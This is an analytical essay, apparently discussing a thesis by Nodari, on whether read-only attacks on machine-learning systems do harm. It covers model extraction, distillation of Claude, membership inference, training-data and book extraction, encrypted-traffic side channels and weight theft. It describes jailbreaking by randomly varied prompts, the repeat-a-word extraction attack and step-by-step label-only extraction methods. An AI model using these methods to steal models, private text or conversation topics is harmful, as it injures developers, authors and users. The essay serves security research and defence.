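Nodari claims that read access may be enough to extract a model. This seems to conflict with the analysis of the same attack by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who treat a customer's control over the inputs as an ability to write and attribute the theft to controlling inputs and observing outputs together.

The two descriptions are compatible because the attacker sends only their own inputs. Unless the provider retrains on what customers send, these queries don't change the system for anyone else, so extraction needs only read access.

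Most practical extraction attacks use query access, so the word "read" is misleading if it suggests eavesdropping. An eavesdropper with a log of scores could copy a logistic regression, but couldn't carry out an attack that must search for the boundary between two classes. Encrypting traffic and securing logs stops the eavesdropper, but a company that sells predictions to the public still gives every customer the access that most extraction attacks need.

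### Copying an agent by watching it

Passive reading is more useful against agents that act in public. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, or state. Someone who records the states and the actions that followed can use these pairs to train a copy of the policy that predicts the action from the state. This is called behavioural cloning, and engineers also use it legitimately, for example to train a driving system on recordings of human drivers.

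The observer sees only the states that the agent visits, so the copy can fail in others. Suppose the copy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in familiar states. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it to a state the original never visited, and it chooses wrongly from then on. Over a 100-step task, it would make about five wrong choices on average, compared with 0.1 if it could recover after each mistake. An attacker with query access could query the policy in the unfamiliar states and add the resulting actions to the training data.

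The observer also has to see what the agent sees. The agents that Nodari studied track which events have happened, so they may act differently in situations that look identical from outside. An observer who misses some of those events would record contradictory examples. Even a good copy reproduces only the agent's behaviour, because the recording doesn't include the rewards that shaped it.

### Recovering networks from labels alone

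Cryptographers study model extraction because a neural network resembles a cipher, with the weights in place of the secret key. They have focused on the hardest setting, in which the attacker sees only a label such as "dog" or "car". Their method extends the search for a threshold to many dimensions.

It relies on the geometry of ReLU networks. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, and the boundary between "dog" and "car" is flat. Where a neuron switches, the boundary usually bends. Carlini and colleagues use these bends to recover the network one layer at a time:

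1. Take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the line between them to find a point on the boundary.
2. Move along the boundary until it bends, which marks a place where some neuron switches.
3. Collect many bends and group those that come from the same neuron. Together they determine that neuron's weights, up to an unknown multiplier.
4. Work out the sign of the multiplier, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is on.

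An eavesdropper couldn't do this, since each step depends on the answers to the previous ones.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the number of queries and the computing time their method needs grow only polynomially with the size of the network. The best earlier method took exponential time, and its inventors had demonstrated it on networks of at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues tested theirs on a network with 935,370 parameters, but they computed the slope of the boundary from the network's internals, which an outsider could not see. They also left the grouping step out of the running time and assumed that they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They left a complete black-box attack to future work.

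Other researchers have since filled in much of what was missing. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a faster way to group the bends, cutting the time for 2,000 of them from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They then recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, classic image classifier, from labels alone. This took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, and they didn't recover the rest of the network.

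Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the first complete black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels. Finding the signs had been the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' method measures how far the attacker can move from a bend in each direction before a neuron in a later layer switches, and it needs hundreds of bends per neuron. Ito and colleagues instead compare the angles of the boundary on the two sides of each bend. The attacker has already measured these angles, so this step usually takes no further queries. On a test network with five layers of 128 neurons, they gave both methods exact data for 50 bends per neuron. Their method correctly found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, while the older method produced no high-confidence results.

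The complete attack recovered every neuron in networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, except those that never or almost never switch on. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one.

These networks are tiny. The four-layer ones have 13,546 parameters, so the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter, compared with one to five in Tramèr and colleagues' attacks that used scores. Adding two layers increased the parameters by only 4% but required 20 times as many queries.

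Depth may be a fundamental obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines neurons that are almost always on. The attacker learns about a neuron by seeing it switch, which becomes exponentially harder to observe in deeper layers. A single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker has to recover its weights before moving on to the next layer. Ito and colleagues can recover some missing weights from the boundaries of the next layer, but they didn't test this on neurons that are always on because their networks contained none.

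The method also assumes the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would rule out the finely adjusted inputs the method needs.

### Language models

Researchers have recovered some of the weights of a large commercial language model by querying it, though nobody has publicly recovered all of them. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count these directions to find h, then recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

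Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising different tokens into the top few, the attackers could reconstruct the full list of scores. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small models and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, would cost less than $2,000. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The defences they had suggested included stopping customers from adjusting scores and viewing them in the same request.

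Here too, choosing inputs made up for missing detail in the outputs. OpenAI returned only a few scores at a time, so the attackers had to adjust scores to work out the complete list. An eavesdropper with a log of complete score lists could have recovered the same layer without submitting anything.

Most people who copy language models use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, rather than trying to recover the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that replicated performance like that of GPT-3.5 with minimal resources. Attackers rarely have to start from nothing. A company with its own language model can query a better one about only the skills its own model lacks. Jagielski and colleagues had similarly copied an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private images,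 using part of a public collection of 1.3 million images as queries.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning. Some of the prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which turns the answer into a worked example for training. That month, Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get its Gemini models to reveal their full reasoning.

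By Jagielski and colleagues' definitions, these campaigns aimed for accuracy. A competitor wants a model that writes good code, even if the code differs from Claude's. The harm is mainly commercial, since the competitor gets some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the queries. The size of that benefit is hard to estimate. The number of exchanges shows how much effort went into the copying, but not how much of Claude's ability the other models acquired, and all three companies also do their own research.

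### Making extraction more expensive

Providers can't stop customers from seeing outputs, but they can limit how much each output reveals and how many outputs a customer can get. The first four rows of the table give average query counts from Tramèr and colleagues, and the last two give counts from Ito and colleagues. The times assume ten queries a second, about the speed Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon.

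| Victim | Attacker sees | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Scores | 41 | 4 seconds |
| Two-class logistic regression | Labels | 2,050 | 3 minutes |
| Network with one hidden layer | Scores | 5,410 | 9 minutes |
| Network with one hidden layer | Labels | 108,200 | 3 hours |
| Network with four hidden layers | Labels | 5.3 billion | 17 years |
| Network with six hidden layers | Labels | 106 billion | 335 years |

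The figures in the last two rows are so much larger partly because Ito and colleagues recovered the weights themselves, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attack on networks aimed only for agreement with the original model. An attacker could finish much sooner by sending queries in parallel.

Withholding scores makes a simple model 20 to 100 times as expensive to copy, but that may not be enough to deter anyone. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, 108,200 queries would cost about $11. At the same price, the attack on a four-layer network would cost more than $500,000, far more than training such a small network from scratch.

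Rounding the scores gives less protection. If the logistic model with weights 2 and −1 returned scores to two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The copy's scores would be slightly off, but its boundary between the classes would be almost exactly right, so it would nearly always give the same label as the original. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the same type of attack against models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

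They also considered differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any one training record. It doesn't prevent extraction, because it protects the records and not the weights. In their example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero reveals nothing about any record, but anyone can copy the resulting model. They suspected that ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, would be harder to copy, but didn't test this.

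Zhao and colleagues list other defences, including adding noise to outputs, watching for suspicious queries, and watermarking. A watermark is a hidden pattern of behaviour that carries over to copies, so it helps an owner prove theft afterwards but doesn't prevent it. Noise makes the service worse for honest customers too, and Zhao and colleagues consider this trade-off especially difficult where accuracy matters most. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which planting a backdoor in a model made it harder to extract.

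Suspicious queries are easiest to spot when they are numerous or look unusual. Equation-solving takes few queries, and the attacker can send them all in one batch before the provider can react. Distillation takes many, but they can resemble ordinary work. Anthropic reported that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Across all 24,000 accounts, the campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A developer who uses Claude every day could easily exceed that, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would also have stopped many legitimate customers.

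## Why do read-only attacks usually do little damage?

Reading alone doesn't change how a system behaves. An attacker who copies a model by querying it may cost its owner a great deal, but the model still gives other customers the same answers. This is the best support for Nodari's claim that read-only attacks usually do little damage, although the thesis doesn't state it explicitly.

Nodari's argument rests on how few attacks, mostly weak ones, are available to someone who can only read, especially a black-box attacker who arrives after deployment. But a short list of attacks doesn't make a system safe, because an attacker needs only one that works, so the kinds of attack left matter more than their number.

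### What each restriction removes

Most of what remains are inference attacks, in which the attacker works out something hidden from what a model reveals. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, describe five types:

- Membership inference: finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Property inference: learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as its ratio of men to women.
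- Attribute inference: using a model and public facts about a person to work out a private one.
- Model inversion: reconstructing training data, such as a photograph of a face.
- Model inference: another name for model extraction.

The table adds Nodari's three restrictions one at a time.

| The attacker is limited to | Attacks this rules out | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Poisoning, altering other people's inputs or outputs, changing the weights | Copying stored data or weights, all inference attacks |
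| Reading, without knowledge of the internals | Copying the weights directly, inference attacks that use them | Copying stored data, inference from inputs and outputs |
| Reading, without knowledge of the internals, after deployment | Copying data during training, spying on the training process | Inference from the finished model's inputs and outputs, eavesdropping on its traffic |

Spying on the training process can be a serious attack. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending a central server updates to the model instead of their data. Wu and colleagues note that a malicious server can still use model inversion to steal the data. An attacker who gains access only after deployment can't spy on training in this way.

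All five types of inference attack remain possible in some form under the three restrictions. But every attack in the last row gives the attacker information without making the system work worse.

### Why watching leaves behaviour unchanged

Let T be a complete record of what the system receives from everyone except the attacker, and of what it does for them and when. T is random, because users behave unpredictably and some models choose their outputs partly by chance. If the attacker only observes, nothing they do affects T, so its probability distribution is the same with and without them:

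P(T | attacker) = P(T | no attacker)

Now let L(T) be any loss that depends on T alone, such as the number of legitimate messages that a spam filter sends to the spam folder. Since T has the same distribution in both cases, so does L(T), and the expected loss is the same:

E[L(T) | attacker] = E[L(T) | no attacker]

Suppose the filter misfiles an average of 50 legitimate messages a day. If an eavesdropper records every verdict, the average will still be 50. Days with unusually many errors will be no more likely, because eavesdropping doesn't change the distribution of errors.

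This argument doesn't depend on Nodari's other two restrictions, that the attacker is black-box and has no access until deployment. Those restrictions limit what the attacker can learn, but reading doesn't affect the system's behaviour with or without them. Someone who reads the entire archive during training and then copies the weights also leaves T unchanged.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists call this kind of independence noninterference, a concept Goguen and Meseguer introduced in their 1982 paper, *Security Policies and Security Models*. Its abstract also mentions restricting rights to "read, add, modify, or delete information", a division very close to Nodari's.

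Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a concise definition: one party doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second later sees. To check this, take any sequence of actions α and delete the first party's actions from it, which gives purge(α). Then let the second party take one more action, a. The result must be the same after either sequence:

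output(α, a) = output(purge(α), a)

Suppose a spammer tests a draft on a private mailbox, and then Ben receives a message from a colleague. The spammer's test should not affect where the filter puts Ben's message, unless the filter trains on the draft.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition is best known as a way to protect secrets. Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, divides users into those with high and low security clearance, and requires that the high users' actions have no effect on what the low users see, so that the low users can't learn what the high users are doing. For a read-only attacker, the requirement is that the attacker's actions have no effect on what the honest users see, so it protects integrity instead of confidentiality.

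Ryan points out that noninterference is asymmetrical. Preventing one group from influencing another doesn't prevent influence in the opposite direction. An attacker may therefore have no effect on honest users but still observe everything they do.

The original definition also assumes a deterministic system and ignores timing. Using probability distributions accounts for randomness, but T must also include timing. Otherwise, an attacker whose queries delayed everyone else's answers would count as harmless.

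### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that observation has no side effects. Ryan criticises Bell and LaPadula's early model of access to classified files for assuming this. Reading over a network usually involves messages in both directions. Ryan gives the example of devices designed to pass data only one way, which still send some control signals back so that their buffers don't overflow. In a machine-learning system, an attacker who downloads an enormous log might slow the server down, and a query might end up in the training data.

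The argument that read-only attacks do little damage also assumes that the attacker never acts on what they learn. Nodari discusses agents that manage investments. If someone could see which shares such an agent was about to buy, the agent would be unaffected until that person bought the shares first and drove up the price. Nodari also observes that attackers who want to steer an agent's decisions typically need some knowledge of the model or a way to extract it, and that many attacks proceed in stages. Reading is often only the first stage, and the argument doesn't cover the stages that follow.

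Also, only the system's behaviour can count as harm in L(T). An attacker can steal a model or learn a patient's diagnosis while the system behaves perfectly, so L(T) doesn't include that loss. The result therefore applies to integrity and availability, but not to confidentiality.

Reading looks especially weak in Nodari's thesis because the attacker's goal is denial of service, which here means making the agent perform badly. Reading alone can't do that. How much it harms confidentiality depends on how much attackers can learn, which is a matter for experiments.

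### Membership inference

Membership inference, which researchers have tested extensively, needs only read access but can do real harm. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model only on patients with HIV. Anyone who learned that a person's record was in the training data would also learn the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues suggest that a company could check its own customers against a competitor's model to find the ones they share.

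*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test as a game. The tester flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or a similar record that was not in it (a non-member). The attacker receives the record and some access to the model, then returns a score for how likely the record is to be a member.

The simplest membership inference attack on a language model uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text usually raises these probabilities, so high ones suggest that the text was in the training data. But a model also assigns high probabilities to clichés and legal boilerplate that it has never seen in that exact form. Stronger attacks correct for this by comparing the target with reference models. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many models similar to the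 target, some with the text and some without it, then checks which group's scores the target's score looks more like.

Two measures of an attack's success are common. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The other measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. The tester sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it correctly flags. Guessing would flag 1% of members.

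The second measure is more informative if the attacker wants to make a confident claim about one person or document. An attack can have a respectable AUC because it ranks members slightly higher than non-members on average, even if it can't confidently identify any of them.

### Results on large language models

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually well-controlled test. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and methods. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these substitutions, so it showed how the new model would have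 behaved without the added documents.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents, in which the model saw one document once and the other never. Seeing a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its partner. This effect was easy to detect across thousands of documents but varied a lot between them. Even with the developer's model as an ideal reference, the main attack had an AUC of 0.767 and caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A version that allowed for random variation within each document caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no attack caught more than 1.6%.

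Read-only attacks are difficult partly because a model also learns from similar documents. After training on many new scientific papers, the OLMo model assigned higher probabilities even to papers outside its training data. This increase was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

Attackers also face a base-rate problem, since most of the records they might test aren't members. Jebreel and colleagues calculate an attack's precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, as

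precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the share of members among the records tested, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 are members. With the 3.8% and 1% rates above, the attack would flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, a precision of 0.8%. If half the documents were members, precision would be 79%.

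Attacks were also weak in other recent tests. Wang and colleagues tried six on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two attacks that reached this score, which was among the simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how small an ordinary compression program can make it. This attack averaged 0.59 on data from the first and longest stage of training, but 0.78 on data from the middle stage, where a collection of mathematics problems was particularly easy to detect.

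Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether attacks were failing only because they lacked reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters each, to run the LiRA attack at full strength. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the target model typically, with one pass through the data.

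Many earlier results were stronger than these, partly because of how researchers chose their test data. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues describe a simple classifier that used only the words in each article, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best attack reported on that benchmark. Attacks could therefore score well by recognising newer articles.

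*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises two explanations from 2024 for why single documents are hard to detect. The training data is enormous and the model sees most of it about once, so each document has little effect. Near-duplicates also blur the line between members and non-members. If a model trained on one copy of a press release, it's unclear whether a slightly different copy should count as a member.

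### Where membership inference works better

Repeating documents in the training data makes them much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues included scientific papers eight times, their attack detected 79% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, though they tested only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's AUC rose to 0.797 for a model trained on the same data ten times.

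Short, formulaic texts can also be vulnerable. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document and correctly identified as training data 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. To set such thresholds, an attacker needs similar documents that they know weren't in the training data.

A whole collection is also much easier to detect than a single document, because random differences between documents partly cancel out. With the ideal reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive, even if it couldn't prove this for any single article. The publisher would need comparable unused articles and a reference model close to the target.

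The type of model matters too. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage rather than adding one token at a time. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the best attacks had an average AUC of about 0.88. One of them identified 15% to 40% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the type of text, and 4% to 18% at a 0.1% rate.

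Whether such an attack is a serious threat depends partly on how certain the attacker has to be. Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% when one record in ten is a member. By their formula, the true-positive rate must be at least 171 times the false-positive rate. No attack can meet this standard at a 1% false-positive rate, since even one that caught every member would have a precision of only 92%. At a 0.1% rate, an attack has to catch about 17% of members, so the attack on diffusion models barely meets the standard on the most vulnerable type of text.

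Jebreel and colleagues also require that the target model performs competitively and doesn't overfit (do much better on its training data than on new data), that the attack doesn't take too many resources, and that membership would reveal something sensitive. They conclude that attacks on classifiers don't meet all these conditions at once and are a weak threat in practice. This seems right if an attack counts as a threat only when it proves that someone's record was used. But an insurer that raised its estimate of an applicant's chance of having a disease from 10% to 60% might refuse to cover them without needing to be 95% sure.

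Weak membership inference also doesn't show that a model's training data is protected from other attacks. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. But a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these would have required more than 230,000 attempts. The two attacks seem to pick up different kinds of memorisation, so researchers have to test extraction separately.

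### More attackers or more powerful attacks

An attack that requires less access is available to more people but usually achieves less. Nodari makes this point about attackers' knowledge of their target. White-box attacks show the most damage an attacker could do, but few attackers know that much. Black-box attacks are far more common and usually have a lower impact.

The trade-off follows from monotonicity, meaning that extra access never makes a feasible attack infeasible. Removing access therefore either reduces the most harm an attacker could do or leaves it unchanged. Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows both outcomes. The table gives the AUC of the same basic attack with different reference models.

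| Reference model | What the attacker needs besides the target's token probabilities | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.519 |
| Earlier version of the target | A version published before the last stage of training | 0.603 |
| Retrained model | The training method, the same data and enough computing power | 0.745 |
| Identical model without the added documents | The exact training run, which no real attacker has | 0.767 |

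Anyone who can see token probabilities can carry out the first attack, but it's barely better than guessing. Retraining the model works almost as well as having the ideal reference, but few attackers could afford to retrain a large model, and most developers don't publish the data needed to do it.

Many services don't reveal token probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier attacks using only a model's text were poor at detecting its main training data but highly effective at detecting the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The paper also introduces a text-only attack that performs about as well as advanced attacks that use probabilities. Restricting access therefore doesn't always weaken an attack for long, although those advanced attacks are often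 weak themselves.

Nodari faced the same trade-off when designing attacks for the thesis. Nodari wanted attacks that apply in many situations, require little of the attacker, are easy to carry out and have a high impact. The first three aims favour an attacker with little access, so Nodari tried to assume a black-box attacker who arrives after deployment. But a high impact requires an attacker who can change something.

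The agents in the thesis use a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task. The agent moves between stages when a detector reports certain events, and the diagram determines its rewards during training. The developer fixes the diagram before training, and the rewards matter only during training, so an attacker limited to deployment could target only the agent's record of which stage it had reached. An attacker can corrupt this record by interfering with the reported events, but not just by reading them, so Nodari allowed the attacker some write access.

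## When does reading lead to serious harm?

An attacker who only reads can do serious harm, even though the system keeps behaving as before. Sometimes the disclosure itself is the harm, as when someone recovers private text from a model, learns what a person has asked a chatbot, or steals a model's weights. In other cases, the attacker uses what they read to plan a change to the system.

### Recovering training text

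An attacker can use membership inference only to learn whether a text they already have was in the training data. Training-data extraction can give them text they don't have, because language models memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training text from ChatGPT using only query access. When they gave the model random fragments of web text to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. But when they asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, it often began producing unrelated text after several hundred repetitions. Some of that text was copied from its training data.

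To confirm this, they searched nine terabytes of public web text for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained real ones that the model had memorised.

The attackers couldn't choose whose details they got, and their method failed on every other deployed model they tried. They also gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. But the experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading, since the model had memorised the same text even when earlier attacks failed to extract it.

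Recovering a particular work is harder than collecting whatever a model produces. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could see only the models' text, not token probabilities. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, then kept asking for more.

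Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the instruction immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the attackers sent many versions of the instruction with random changes to capitals, spelling and word order until one worked. This is a simple form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

To measure success, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. If these passages contain m matching words and the book has |B| words in total, then

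share recovered = m / |B|

The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Versions of the instruction tried | Requests to continue | Share recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
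| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

These results are close to a best case for the attacker. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and they adjusted the settings for each model. Even so, most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every model failed at the first step.

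Anyone can buy a Harry Potter book for much less than $120, so the attacker gains little from extracting the text. The harm is mainly to authors, and to developers who have to defend their use of books in court. Famous novels are also a poor basis for estimating the risk to private documents, because training data usually contains many copies of a famous novel but may contain a private letter only once.

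### Fine-tuning to recover more

An attacker who can also fine-tune a model can recover text that it otherwise withholds. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, split novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original text. Given summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books.

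Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers, and fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well. Synthetic stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the model memorised during its original training.

The percentages aren't comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues, because this measure is much looser. It counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. When models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on another, they covered 48.5% of a book on average, but more than three-quarters of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. The strongest result is that GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

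An attacker without the book would find this method hard to use, because they would have to know the plot of every excerpt and couldn't tell which of the 100 attempts was accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models have memorised than of what an attacker could recover.

Fine-tuning takes more than read access. The attacker has to add training data and alter the weights of a private copy of the model, though other customers' versions stay unchanged. A provider can refuse to offer fine-tuning and still sell answers to queries.

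### Learning what people ask from encrypted traffic

The attacks so far use queries, but a network eavesdropper can learn something about other people's conversations without sending anything to them or to the chatbot during the attack.

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces, so that users can start reading before it is complete. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not how many there are, because

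size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

The eavesdropper therefore sees a series of sizes and time gaps that depends on the answer, and so on the question. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this series was enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic and tested them on new wordings.

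McDonald and Bar Or measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the classifier's average precision as it catches more of the target conversations. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. They write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their detailed results show only 12 clearly above that mark.

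They project that, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish this. If r is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for precision becomes

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

For four of the models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly 10.5%, so "100%" seems to mean that the classifier made no false alarms in a test of that size. But a classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of one in 780 would have about a 5% chance of making none in such a test. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the target conversations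 would have a precision of 1.5%.

Even 1.5% may be enough to do harm. It is 150 times the starting rate of one in 10,000, and a government that monitors a whole population could use it to decide whom to watch more closely. An eavesdropper can also be more confident after seeing several suspicious conversations from the same person than after seeing just one.

Of the attacks described so far, this one comes closest to purely passive reading, although the eavesdropper first needs ordinary query access to collect examples for training the classifier. An internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could carry it out. *NetEcho* (2025) tries to recover the text of conversations by estimating the number of tokens in each packet and the length of those tokens in characters.

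Providers can make traffic less informative by adding random padding, sending several tokens at once, or mixing in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested these measures on GPT-4o mini and found that each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, though they judged that padding probably made the attack impractical for now. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined to introduce fixes, and some never replied.

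### Stealing the weights

An attacker who can read the file that holds a model's weights can make an exact copy in the time it takes to transfer the file, so they don't need to reconstruct the model from its answers. In the query attacks on small networks described earlier, recovering the weights from labels alone took billions of queries.

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An intruder could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to ten million bits a second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the owner much longer to notice.

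The owner can't take back a stolen model, and none of the provider's safeguards apply to it. The thief can run it without monitoring and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. They can also extract training data more easily than a customer could. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work that recovered an entire Harry Potter book almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, by controlling how the model chose each token. Commercial services don't give customers that much control. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced books readily, while the version trained to follow instructions rarely did. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost ability, so a thief who stole only the second version could still extract much of the text.

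In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum. Downloading the files required only read access and did not affect Meta's own copy.

A threat model can treat weight theft as very harmful and still leave the most capable thieves out of scope. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protection for the model's weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The measures included limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company.

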